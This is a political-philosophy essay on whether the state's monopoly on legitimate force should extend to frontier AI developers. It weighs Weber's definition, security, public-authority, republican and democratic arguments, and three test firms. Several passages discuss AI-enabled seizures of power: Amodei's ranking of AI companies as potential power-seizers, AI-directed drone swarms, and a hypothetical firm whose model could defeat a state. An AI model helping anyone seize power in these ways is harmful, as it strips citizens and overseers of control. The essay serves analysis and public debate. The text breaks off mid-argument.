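# Does the state monopoly on legitimate force cover frontier AI developers?

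## The claim that states cannot let private firms hold decisive AI

The state monopoly principle holds that only the state may use force within its territory or authorise others to use it. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the principle its best-known wording in 1919. Civilian control is a separate doctrine under which armed forces obey elected officials, who answer to voters, a legislature and the law. Both ideas developed around armies, police forces and militias. In 2026 several writers, mostly American, have applied them to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

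In March 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that a state cannot let a private company hold AI with a decisive capability, meaning one large enough to settle a conflict with a state. The economics blogger Noah Smith took the argument further the same month in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. Both were responding to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over limits on military use of its models, but their reasoning would apply to any firm in a similar position.

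### What a developer owns

A developer's main asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training sets these numbers through a very large computation, and the finished weights are a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model, and a thief can copy the files without removing the originals. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, that a trained model is software, which makes its spread hard to prevent.

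The computers are harder to obtain, because training and running a frontier model takes datacenters full of specialised chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the machines that train one very powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it. Anthropic does not control all the machines it needs. It relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for hosting, as Stratechery notes, so a government that wanted to stop Anthropic could begin with its suppliers. A frontier developer also employs the people who know how to train the next model and get the most out of the present one.

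### How customers reach a model, and what the developer keeps

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They use a website or an app, or their own software sends requests over a network, and the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. For secret material, governments use a closed version of this arrangement. Anthropic's model Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and a platform run by the software contractor Palantir, according to a Semafor report that Stratechery quotes. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Amodei said Anthropic had also built custom models for national security work.

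The interviewer asked why Anthropic should be any different from Boeing, which builds aircraft for the military and does not tell it what to do with them. Part of the answer lies in how the product works. An aircraft maker hands over the aircraft. The developer of a hosted model still has several ways to affect what the customer can do:

- It can write limits into the contract.
- It can train the model to refuse some requests. Amodei told CBS News that the disagreement was not only about terms of use, because the model has a "personality" and does some things reliably and others not.
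- It can run filters alongside the model. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a classifier, a program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, and Amodei reports that the company regularly upgrades it. On some models these classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running them.
- It can stop selling, or decline to sell the next version. Models improve so fast that a customer left with an old one soon has an inferior one.

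A usage restriction is a contract term or built-in refusal by which a developer limits what a customer may do with its model. The power this gives the developer depends on whether the customer can switch to another supplier. Amodei told CBS News that the government was free to use another contractor. He also said in the interview that military officers had told him losing Claude would set them back six months, twelve months or longer.

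Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it, and the developer cannot switch it off or take it back. Most of the powers in the list disappear for such a model.

### The argument in four steps

Neither Thompson nor Smith numbers his premises. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. To function as a state, a state needs a monopoly on force within its territory.
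2. Frontier AI is, or will become, a decisive means of force. A means of force is a thing whose possession gives its holder the ability to coerce or destroy, such as a weapon or an armed unit.
3. A private firm holds it.
4. So the state must subordinate the firm or take control of the AI.

Few people would object to the claim if it were about "a nuclear arsenal" instead of "frontier AI", so most of the dispute is about whether AI belongs in that sentence. Several of the words are also ambiguous. "Is, or will become" covers both a present danger and a forecast, and a forecast leaves open when the state may act on it. "Holds" is simple for a bomb in a bunker but less so for files on rented computers. "Must" can mean that states will inevitably do this or that they are right to, and Thompson and Smith differ on this point.

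### Thompson's prediction and Smith's advice

Thompson, writing in Stratechery, begins with international law, which he calls fake because nobody stands above states to enforce it. He argues that relations between states depend on who can coerce whom, and that a single capability can change this. The United States can bomb Iran, but North Korea is a different matter because it has nuclear weapons. If AI matters as much as its makers predict, he argues, a company that controls it and insists on deciding how the military may use it is building a power base that could rival the military. In his view, the United States has two options. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves the decisions to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. Thompson grants that the models of March 2026 were nowhere near rivalling the US military, but he is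 concerned with where they are heading.

Thompson agrees with Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, who had argued publicly that elected leaders, not executives, should govern the armed forces. But he calls his own, separate point "much more basic and brutal": no government will tolerate an independent centre of power that seeks to escape its control.

Smith introduces the phrase "monopoly on the use of force", which does not appear in Thompson's essay. He argues in Noahpinion that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws, defend the country, keep the public safe or carry out the will of the people. In his view, American law reflects this, since a citizen may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. People in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon,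 so a company that demands full control of it is asking for something no state grants to anybody. Smith imagines that if one firm alone commanded a superintelligent AI, its head would be "Emperor of Earth" whether or not he wanted the title. He also imagines a handful of firms ruling as warlords. He concludes that AI companies can either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force, and recommends that they submit.

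In his bomb example, Smith concedes that one bomb would not defeat the US military and would only let its owner destroy a city that the military could not protect. This is a much lower standard than being able to defeat a state, and Smith uses both standards.

Thompson mostly predicts what states will do, while Smith tells firms what they ought to accept. Thompson also says he would rather have Congress and the President decide than an executive in San Francisco, and Smith also predicts that any state will try to seize frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. But a prediction and a claim about obligation need different support. A shopkeeper may correctly predict that a gang will punish anyone who refuses to pay, and still owe the gang nothing. Similarly, Thompson could be right about what Washington would do to a rival without having shown that Washington would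 be entitled to do it. Smith's argument depends on that entitlement, so he gives reasons for the monopoly.

Early readers mostly took Thompson to be making a recommendation. The blogger John Gruber (2026) reports that the journalist Nilay Patel read the passage with the two options as a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations.

The argument has since gained supporters well beyond technology commentators. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman argued from the left for the more drastic half of step 4, on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

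### What developers have said about their own products

Much of the support for step 2, that frontier AI is or will be a decisive means of force, comes from the people who build it. Critics most often quote a remark by Amodei. In January 2026, as the United States moved to let the chip maker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, he called the idea crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He repeated the comparison in his essay that month.

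In both places Amodei was talking about exporting chips to a rival state. He did not liken a company that owns a model to a company that owns a bomb. Thompson makes that comparison in Stratechery by reading the analogy literally. When he writes that Amodei had "already answered the question" of why a government might want to cripple such a company, he credits Amodei with more than Amodei said.

*The Adolescence of Technology* offers better evidence. In it, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If 50 million such people appeared somewhere in the world around 2027, he writes, a national security adviser might report to the head of state that this was the most serious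 threat in a century, possibly ever. He describes swarms of armed drones under AI control that could defeat any military, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a state that had powerful AI.

This argument depends on AI becoming powerful enough to be decisive. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further, and that his concerns might prove moot. He also has a stake in the subject. CBS News reported in November 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley call him an alarmist who overstates the risks. In April 2026, when Anthropic called a new model too dangerous to release, Thompson addressed that suspicion in Stratechery's *myth and mythos*. He acknowledged reasons to be sceptical, but added that if the company was right, the concerns went deeper still.

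Amodei's essay ranks AI companies fourth among the actors who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacenters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted that passage when the essay appeared. Companies have the datacenters, the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He writes that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what a seizure of power would take would be illegal for them or at least very suspicious. The abuse he describes is brainwashing users, not armed attack, although he suggests that companies might publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware.

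Amodei accepts much of the worry, but not step 4. He told CBS News in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. By September 2026 he preferred some form of joint governance to control by the government alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026).

Nuclear language is just as common in government. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a US congressional commission that recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds the analogy useful on one point, which is that the head of an AI company can make a highly consequential decision almost as freely as an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. But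 nobody releases nuclear weapons to the public, whereas the harm from AI, Gibbons argues, comes later, when people use a released model maliciously.

The second half of Smith's essay is about the same worry, with the example of an angry teenager who uses an AI agent to obtain a lethal virus. The danger there comes from what customers can do with the product, and it would call for rules on who may use AI agents, like the rules on who may own a gun. A state could bring every developer under its authority and still have this problem.

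The main counter-claim is that AI is too general-purpose to count as an instrument of force. Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that AI is not a weapon. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* compares it to electricity, which has many uses across the economy and no single intended purpose.

### Three test firms and six questions

Thompson and Smith both shift from discussing a supplier that disputes contract terms to discussing a firm that could overpower the United States. Three test firms help distinguish these cases.

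- Firm A sells a general assistant to the public. People use it to write, code and look things up, and it has no military customers.
- Firm B supplies a military under usage restrictions. Anthropic was in roughly this position at the start of 2026.
- Firm C is hypothetical. It holds a model that could defeat the forces of its own state.

For each firm, take the questions in this order:

1. Which version of the state monopoly principle does the speaker mean?
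2. Do the reasons for that version apply to a company that develops AI?
3. Is a general-purpose model a means of force?
4. If it is, could it defeat or disable a state, and which one?
5. What does civilian control of the military ask of a supplier?
6. What may the state then demand of the firm?

The fifth question does not depend on the fourth, because a supplier that could not defeat anyone can still affect what an army can do by refusing a sale or attaching conditions to it.

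## Which version of the state monopoly on force is being applied

Smith's phrase "monopoly on the use of force" shortens a sentence from a lecture Max Weber gave in Munich, and the omitted words change what the principle forbids.

### Weber's definition, word by word

Weber (1919) argues in *Politics as a Vocation* that the state can't be defined by its tasks, because states have taken on almost every task at some time and no task has always belonged to them alone. He defines it instead by the means that all states share, physical force. The modern state, in his definition, is a community of people that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory.

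- "Successfully" is a matter of fact. A government in exile may claim the monopoly, but it is not a state in Weber's sense while nobody at home goes along with it. In the German text, Weber's *Politik als Beruf*, the words are "mit Erfolg" (with success), and they have no brackets around them.
- "Claims" means that the state asserts an exclusive right. It does not have to carry out all the violence itself, and a robbery does not refute the claim.
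- "Legitimate" means "considered to be legitimate", as Weber explains a little later. People may accept a ruler out of tradition, out of devotion to a leader, or because they believe in the legal rules that gave him office. Weber does not ask whether they are right to, so a tyranny can meet his definition.
- "Territory" is part of the definition too, as Weber points out. The monopoly ends at the border.

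In the lecture's next sentence, which matters most for private companies, Weber writes that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force "only to the extent to which the state permits it". He expects private force to exist, and he treats the state as the source of any right to use it. The German verbs show that he is reporting an attitude. People ascribe the right to others only so far as the state allows, and the state "gilt als" (counts as) its only source. He also presents this as a feature of his own time, since kin groups and many other bodies had once treated the use of force as normal.

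Without the words "legitimate" and "claims", the sentence would be false of every state that has existed, because private individuals also use force, such as nightclub bouncers and people who fight off a burglar.

Before Weber, the French jurist Jean Bodin defined sovereignty in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576) as absolute and perpetual power, and counted the decision over war and peace among its marks. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave the sovereign command of the armed forces and added that whoever has that command is sovereign, even without any other appointment. Bodin and Hobbes were arguing about what a ruler is entitled to, while Weber was describing what states are like.

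### How rulers took over the means of war

A later passage of the lecture gives more support to the view that the state should own its most important military technology. In it, Weber sorts states by who owns what they need to govern, such as money, buildings, horses and war material. Under feudalism, much of this belonged to the vassals. A vassal paid for the administration and courts of his district himself, and he brought his own equipment and provisions to war. His lord had to rely on the vassal's personal loyalty and on being the source of his right to the land. Many such owners took part in politics only when their overlord expressly demanded it, and otherwise used their privileges to earn rents or profits.

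Princes gradually ended this arrangement. They raised armies that they fed and armed from their own stores, and they took the means of war, administration and finance from the private holders. Weber compares this to capitalist firms displacing independent craftsmen. By the end, no official owns "the buildings, stores, tools, and war machines he controls", just as a factory worker does not own the machines.

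An army that depends on a hosted AI model has partly returned to the older, feudal arrangement. Neither its officers nor the state owns the model, and the owner can attach conditions to its use or decline to supply the next version. The comparison is limited because a vassal also commanded soldiers and judged cases, which a software supplier does not do.

Weber's wording also doesn't require the state to own the goods needed for violence. He says that organised rule requires control of them, which a state can have through a contract or a statute. An army that rents lorries has enough control over them if it has a legal right to keep them in wartime. For a hosted model, the practical question is therefore whether the state could keep it running if the company objected.

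The passage does not support taking over companies in general. The leaders of the German revolution of 1918 had gained control of the state's staff and equipment, and Weber considers whether they could also expropriate capitalist enterprises. He calls that "a different question", because running an enterprise follows quite different laws from running an administration, and he declines to answer it.

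### The permission, superiority and custody versions

Three different principles go by the name of the state monopoly on force. Each comes with its own test.

- Permission version: private force is acceptable if the state authorises it and can withdraw the authorisation. To apply it, find out who is using force, and on whose authority.
- Superiority version: no private body may be able to defeat or disable the state, whether or not it ever tries. To apply it, ask who would win if the state tried to compel the body and the body resisted.
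- Custody version: the state must itself hold the most powerful means of force. To apply it, list the most powerful means and see who has them.

A case can satisfy one version and violate another. A state-licensed militia stronger than the state's own army would satisfy the permission version but violate the superiority version. A state that held every heavy weapon in the country would satisfy the custody version, even if a private group could disable the state by shutting down its electricity grid and military communications.

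The permission version comes straight from Weber's text. It is close to a paraphrase of his sentence about what the state permits.

The only word in Weber's definition that could support the superiority version, which says no private body should be able to defeat the state, is "successfully". The state's claim would fail if a private body defeated the state, but it can succeed even if a private body is able to. Almost any national army could overpower the politicians who command it, yet the state's claim succeeds because the soldiers obey. The superiority version therefore needs a further premise, for example that a state should never have to rely on the goodwill of a private body. Many people would accept that premise, but Weber does not supply it. Hobbes comes closer when he remarks that command of the armed forces already makes someone sovereign.

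The only support for the custody version is Weber's history of the princes. The strongest evidence there is his statement that the separation of officials from the material means of administration is "essential for the concept of state". That statement is about the state's own staff. It means that a general may not own his regiment's guns, but it does not settle who may own the factory that makes them. Krupp, a private company, was making guns for the German army when Weber was writing, and he did not think this stopped Germany from being a state. However, Krupp handed over the guns, while the developer of a hosted model keeps the weights.

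### The tank and the bomb in American law

Smith's two examples from American law in Noahpinion are bans on private nuclear bombs and on tanks with working main guns. The ban on nuclear bombs exists, but federal law does not ban the tanks.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires registration of certain weapons, including machine guns and "destructive devices". ATF, the federal firearms agency, defines destructive devices to include nearly every gun with a bore of more than half an inch, which covers the main gun of any tank. ATF's 2012 guide, *National Firearms Act (NFA)*, lists anti-tank guns among its examples. According to the guide, a private person can acquire such a weapon by taking over a registered one from its lawful owner after ATF approves the transfer, or by getting ATF's approval before making one. Applicants submit fingerprints and a photograph. ATF's *Rate of tax* still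 sets a $200 transfer tax for machine guns and destructive devices, although Congress changed the tax for the other weapons under the Act in July 2025, as the Federal Register (2026) records. A shell with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive is also a destructive device, which makes ammunition for a tank harder to acquire.

Gander Newsroom reported that the same rule applies to tank owners in Michigan, where a working main gun requires registration with the agency, a tax stamp and background checks. The Daily Dot found a dealer advertising a battle tank with a live 120mm cannon and ten projectiles for about $250,000. According to the advertisement, the gun was on the federal register.

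Smith is more accurate about practice. The chance of approval for a working tank cannon is slim in some states and non-existent in others, according to Jalopnik's *Owning A Military Tank Is Legal In All 50 States*. The agency will not approve an application where state or local law forbids the weapon. Someone who already has an unregistered gun cannot register it and may face up to ten years in prison. Still, this is a permission rule, under which a private person may hold a weapon of war if the state approves. The state keeps a list of approved holders and prosecutes people who hold such weapons without approval.

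Section 2122 in GovInfo's *Title 42*, the federal code on public health and welfare, makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon, or to take part in developing one. Section 2121 exempts the government's own weapons programme, but a private person cannot get permission by filing a form or paying a tax. The penalty, set out in a related section on GovInfo, is at least 25 years in prison and possibly life.

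The bomb is therefore an example of the custody version. But section 2131 of the same title allows private companies to possess and use nuclear facilities, including reactors, under a federal licence, even though reactors and bombs depend on the same physics. So someone who says that the state should treat AI "like nuclear technology" has not specified which version they mean.

### The versions applied to six cases

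The table applies each version to a security guard, Smith's two examples and the three test firms: A, which has a public assistant; B, which has a military customer; and C, a hypothetical firm that could defeat its own state's forces.

| Case | Permission version | Superiority version | Custody version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | Acceptable within the law | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Privately owned tank with a registered live gun | Acceptable | Acceptable, since an army could easily defeat it | Depends on where the line falls; US federal law puts it above tanks |
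| Privately owned nuclear bomb | Unacceptable, but only because the state has not permitted it | Unacceptable if the loss of a city would disable the state | Unacceptable |
| Firm A | Acceptable; the firm uses no force | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless a general model is itself among the most powerful means of force |
| Firm B | Acceptable; the military uses the force, on the state's authority | Acceptable, unless the army could not function without the model | Unacceptable if the model is among the most powerful means of force |
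| Firm C | Acceptable on paper | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

A weakness of the permission version is that it sets no limit on what a state may authorise. A government that licensed private nuclear weapons would still comply with it. Most people would object to those licences, so they must also hold a second principle.

How the superiority version applies to the bomb depends on which state the speaker has in mind, and on whether "disable" includes terrible damage that leaves the government standing. A single bomb could not defeat the United States, as Smith concedes, but it might well destroy a city-state.

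Firm B has done nothing that the permission version forbids, because it neither uses force nor authorises anyone else to use it. When it refuses to let a military use its model for some purpose, it narrows what the military can do with one product. Someone may still object to private conditions on a public army, but that objection concerns civilian control. The superiority version would apply to Firm B only if the army had become so dependent on the model that losing access to it amounted to a defeat. Officers described to Amodei a delay of six or twelve months, which would be a serious loss but would still leave the United States with its armed forces.

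The permission version requires that the state can withdraw its authorisation, and whether Firm C meets this requirement depends on what "can" means. If it means that the state has the legal power, Firm C passes, since a legislature could revoke its licence. If it means that the revocation would take effect, Firm C fails, because nobody could enforce the revocation. The second reading is better, because a permission that the state is unable to take back is hardly a permission. On that reading, both the permission version and the superiority version rule out a firm strong enough to ignore the state. A weak body that uses force without authorisation, such as a small unlicensed militia, still violates only the permission version.

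Smith uses all three versions without distinguishing them. He justifies the monopoly by arguing that a state could not govern if a militia could defeat it, which is the superiority version. His bomb example fits the custody version, and his tank example would too if the law were as he describes it. He advises AI companies to "submit", which a company could do under the permission version by accepting a licence and obeying its terms. A reader can accept his argument about the militia without accepting that the state should hold the models.

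Thompson is more consistent. He says in Stratechery that the United States will not tolerate an "independent power structure" that asserts its independence. This is the superiority version with an added condition about the company's attitude. His first option would let Anthropic keep its models as long as Congress and the President had the final say over their use. He cannot hold the custody version, because a state that wanted to keep the most powerful AI to itself would have to stop developers from publishing it, and he defends open-source AI in the same essay. He argues that the best defence against AI will be other AI, so the technology is safer when many people have it.

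### From a definition to a duty

No duty follows from Weber's sentence, because it is a definition. The most common mistake people make with it is to reason that a state by definition has a monopoly on legitimate force, that an AI company threatens that monopoly, and that the company is therefore obliged to give way. Economists define a monopolist as a seller without competitors, but nobody infers that a new competitor ought to close. If a company did break a state's monopoly on force, all that would follow from the definition is that the state had stopped being a state. Whether people should regret that depends on how the state had treated them and on what came next.

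At the start of "Politics as a Vocation", Weber sets aside all questions about which policies to pursue. When he sums up how rulers took over the means of war, he says he is stating "only the purely conceptual aspect".

To get from the definition of the state to a company's duty to submit, a writer has to add that the monopoly does some good and that this good requires the company to submit. Smith argues the first point. He writes that a state "must" have a monopoly, meaning that it needs one to function as a state, and he lists what a state could no longer do without one. These reasons do not depend on Weber's definition. But Smith also says that companies ought to submit, and the state's need for a monopoly is not enough by itself to establish that.

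Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has spent years calling for more government oversight of frontier AI, makes a related criticism of Thompson. He says Thompson's account may be largely correct as a prediction of how powerful actors behave, but he objects that the essay moves from that prediction to a view about what everyone else should accept. People can foresee that a government will do something harmful or unlawful and still object when it does.

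Wiblin also doubts that the prediction explains what happened to Anthropic. If the government had suddenly started to fear private superweapons, it would presumably have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers. Instead, it punished one company over a contract. This counts against Thompson's explanation of the dispute in March 2026, but not against his forecast about much more powerful AI. Wiblin says he more or less agrees with the general argument for government intervention.

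Thompson had answered earlier critics on the same point. In an interview on TBPN, a live technology talk show, he said the essay "was not a normative article" and that he wished he had included that caveat. By "intolerable", he meant intolerable to "those with power", not necessarily to himself. As an example, he said that the law requires him to pay taxes, but he ultimately pays them because someone with guns would otherwise come to his house.

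The misunderstanding is partly understandable, because Thompson's Stratechery essay uses the phrase "might makes right" about international law and repeats it near the end in a passage about Anthropic. Thompson also closes by saying that the company "needs to align itself with that reality". Given what he said afterwards, that line is most fairly read as advice about survival rather than a claim about duty. If so, Wiblin criticizes a view Thompson didn't intend to express, but the criticism still applies to anyone who cites the essay as proof that AI companies owe the state obedience.

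The tax example also leaves out half of what Weber thought held a state together. He agreed that people obey out of fear and hope of reward, but he thought rulers also depend on a belief in their right to command. A company with the strongest weapon in the country could frighten people into obeying, but it would not have a state's monopoly until they also believed it was entitled to give them orders.

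## Whether the reasons for the monopoly reach an AI firm

Weber gives no moral argument for the state's monopoly on force, so anyone who thinks it should apply to an AI company needs a reason from another source. Political philosophers offer four main ones: security, public authority, freedom from domination, and democratic accountability. Applying one of these to a developer requires knowing whether it counts against having a dangerous capability or only against using it. If it counts only against use, it does not apply to a developer that has never used force on anyone.

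### Security

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people who live without a common power over them will fight even if most of them would rather not. One cause is distrust. A man cannot be sure that his neighbour will leave him alone, so the safe course is to subdue the neighbour first, and the neighbour can reason in the same way. As an argument for the monopoly it runs:

1. When two bodies can both use force and neither can compel the other, each has a reason to strike first.
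2. This leads to war, or to a constant readiness for war that makes ordinary life impossible.
3. Only a power strong enough to overawe everyone removes the reason to strike first.
4. So no private body may have forces that rival the sovereign's.

The conclusion covers holding power as well as using it. For Hobbes, war includes the time between battles, as long as the will to fight is known. He also says that a subject who keeps more servants than his estate and lawful business require is guilty of faction, because the state already protects him. Firms A and B comply with that rule, since their models and computers serve paying customers. Firm C might comply too, because its power to defeat a state could be a by-product of a model it built for ordinary business, with no surplus to give up. Hobbes would probably object to Firm C anyway, because the fear comes from what it can do.

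But the argument doesn't favour the present government over any other strong power. Hobbes held that subjects owe a sovereign obedience only as long as he can protect them. If Firm C defeated the state and then kept the peace, a follower of Hobbes would have to obey Firm C. Smith's case for the monopoly has the same gap, because it gives people a reason to want one supreme power but no reason to want an elected one.

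### Public authority

Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that even well-meaning people need a state. They would disagree about who owns what and who owes what, and without a state nobody's judgement would bind anybody else, so their rights would be only provisional. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein develops this argument in *Force and Freedom* (2009). On his reading, each person is entitled to be independent of other people's choices. Someone who enforces her own view of her rights makes others subject to her choice, even if her view is correct. An official acting within a lawful mandate does not, because the office serves everyone's purposes rather than the official's own.

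1. Nobody may impose a private judgement on others by force, even a correct one.
2. Force is consistent with everyone's freedom only when it is the public's act, under a law made in everyone's name.
3. Only a public authority can perform or authorise such an act.
4. So only a public authority may use force or authorise others to use it.

The legal scholars Dorfman and Harel go further in *The Case Against Privatization* (2012) and doubt that a state can authorise private people at all for some tasks, such as running prisons or fighting as mercenaries. They argue that a private person who does exactly what the state orders conforms to the order but does not execute it, and that nobody can attribute the act to the state. Punishment is supposed to condemn a crime, and war is supposed to serve the public good, but violence that isn't the state's own act does neither. Harel's *Outsourcing Violence?*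 notes that most theorists already accept that only a state may decide to start a war, and disagree only about who may carry out the decision.

This argument is mainly about the use of force. Firm A imposes no judgement on anyone by force. Whether the argument applies to Firm B depends on who performs the act. When a soldier uses a model to plan a supply route, the soldier performs it. If the firm's own staff were contracted to run a system that chose and attacked targets, Dorfman and Harel's objection would apply to them as it does to mercenaries.

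One Kantian argument would apply even to a firm that merely holds the means of force without using them. Kant thought people could force others to join them under common laws without waiting for an attack. If no court could enforce a judgment against Firm C, everyone else's rights against it would be provisional, however well it behaved. On this view, the problem is the firm's immunity from law, so the same objection would apply to a much weaker company that could ignore the courts. *In Defence of Mercenarism* (Fabre 2010) notes that Kant also wanted states to abolish their standing armies because constant readiness for war threatens other states.

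Critics doubt that so much can follow from the difference between public and private. Volokh (2024) reviews two books, one by Dorfman and Harel and one by the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli. He observes that many supposedly fundamental critiques of privatization are not fundamental, or not about privatization, though he calls these two books the most sophisticated attempts at such a critique so far. The philosopher Joseph Heath has less patience with these arguments, which he calls "industrial strength" in *Debating privatization*. He thinks that some privatizations went well and others badly.

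The scale of outsourcing gives the critics some support. Figures in *War and Privatization* (Feldman 2011), an Oxford thesis on private force, show that the US federal government paid 14.6 million people in 2005 and directly employed fewer than a third of them. If nothing a contractor does could count as the state's act, most of those people were not doing the state's work. Dorfman and Harel avoid this result by limiting their claim to certain decisions, but they then need a clear account of which ones.

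### Freedom from domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit revived an older, republican idea of liberty in *Republicanism* (1997). His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit says the slave is unfree, because he lives at the master's mercy and has to keep him in a good mood. On a common view of freedom, the slave is free because the master doesn't interfere.

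1. To have unchecked power to interfere in people's choices is to dominate them, whether or not one uses it.
2. People whom someone dominates are not free, and they have a complaint against the arrangement.
3. A private body that could defeat the state would have such power over everyone whom the state protects.
4. So no private body may have that power unless something checks it.

Of the four arguments, this one applies most easily to a firm that has done nothing, and it is the best available support for the superiority version. Firm C can promise restraint, and its directors may be decent people, but that does not answer the argument, because the same can be true of a slave owner.

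Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a firm's power is "unchecked". Firm A's users can switch to another assistant or sue. If Firm A could quietly shape the opinions of hundreds of millions of people, as Amodei fears AI companies might, those checks would help less, because users would not know they had a reason to leave. Firm B can refuse the army a service, but it would dominate the citizens the army protects only if the army had no other supplier and the firm could withhold the service at will.

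In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson objected that any large enough group of ordinary people could overpower anyone, so by Pettit's standard everybody is always unfree. A defender of Pettit can reply that an unorganised crowd is not an agent and cannot decide to interfere. That reply does not apply to a company, which is organised and can make such a decision.

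A second objection, more damaging to the case for a government takeover of the technology, is that moving an unchecked power from a firm to the state leaves the citizen just as exposed. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that it is foolish to guard against polecats and foxes and then feel safe with lions, and that one ruler in command of 100,000 men is a worse danger than 100,000 separate men. On the republican view, as Cordelli describes it, institutions are valuable because they reduce domination between private parties and, when well designed, domination by the state. The argument therefore requires checks on decisive AI whether a firm or the state holds it, and gives the state no special claim to it.

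### Democratic accountability

The political theorist James Pattison counts democratic control among the things that make an army legitimate. Pattison (2013) lists it beside the fair sharing of the burdens of fighting and the autonomy of those who fight, and he adds that an army's legitimacy often affects whether a particular war is justified. In *The Morality of Private War* (2014), he argues that private military companies are not subject to enough of that control. Feldman gives a version with more exact premises:

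1. A decision to use military force puts many people at considerable risk, including fellow citizens who may suffer the retaliation.
2. Nobody may impose considerable risks on people who have no say in the decision.
3. When a private body decides on war, the people at risk have no say.
4. So private bodies may not authorise war, and public bodies have a right and a duty to prevent them.

In 2004 a group of entrepreneurs from Britain and South Africa plotted to overthrow the ruler of Equatorial Guinea for its oil, without asking anyone in the country. Police at Harare airport arrested the plot's leader, Simon Mann, and about seventy others before they could leave. Feldman calls this kind of act authorising war, and distinguishes it from supplying war, which means carrying out what someone else has authorised. He allows a government to hire private people for rank-and-file military roles if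 it constrains and regulates them. He does not allow it to hire private commanders, because a commander needs powers of punishment, such as imprisonment, that only public officials should have. He also rules out hiring anyone above the commanders, since the most senior officers have substantial influence over politicians' decisions on war.

Firm A neither authorises nor supplies war. Firm B supplies it, but its refusals do not authorise anything. Feldman's reason for keeping private contractors out of the senior officer ranks could still apply to Firm B. If ministers and generals came to depend on its model for advice on whether and how to fight, the people who trained the model would have some of the influence that Feldman wants to deny contractors.

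Firm C doesn't authorise a war by owning a model, but it might expose its neighbours to a risk they never voted on, because a foreign state that feared the model could attack the datacenters where it runs. This extends Feldman's argument, and it would apply equally to a town beside a government missile base, except that the town's residents can vote for the government that runs the base.

Cordelli argues more broadly, in *The Privatized State*, that a government which outsources too many of its powers cannot rule legitimately and returns its citizens to something like a state of nature. For her, the wrong lies in making people's rights depend on the "merely unilateral will of private actors" (quoted in Maffettone's review, also called *The Privatized State*). Icardi's *The Privatized State*, another paper in the same exchange, illustrates this with companies that manage publicly funded health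 care. By deciding which treatment a patient gets, they in effect decide what the patient is entitled to, and Cordelli denies that the government can fix this by formally delegating the power. A security agency that let a vendor's model determine whom to detain would have the same problem, even with a perfect contract. This objection applies to how the government uses the product, so it does not cover a firm that merely holds a model.

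Public officials also make choices that no voter approved. The review *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by bureaucrats faces much the same challenge that Cordelli raises against private contractors. If so, replacing the vendor's engineers with civil servants would not be enough to meet that challenge, and the officials who used the model would need democratic oversight no matter who built it.

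### How a protection company becomes a state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. His argument is relevant to AI firms because it centers on a private company that grows stronger than everyone around it. He starts from Locke's state of nature, in which all people may defend themselves and punish wrongdoers. They judge their own cases badly, which leads to feuds, and the weak cannot enforce their rights.

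1. People band together for protection. Everyone is then always on call, and a quarrelsome member can drag in the rest.
2. Entrepreneurs take over the work and sell protection to clients.
3. Clients of different agencies fall out, and the agencies reach different verdicts. If they fight and one always wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree on a common court.
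4. In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement.

Nozick also explains why the market for protection tends towards monopoly when other markets do not. The value of someone's protection depends on how strong it is compared with other people's, so the second-best policy loses value as more people buy the best one.

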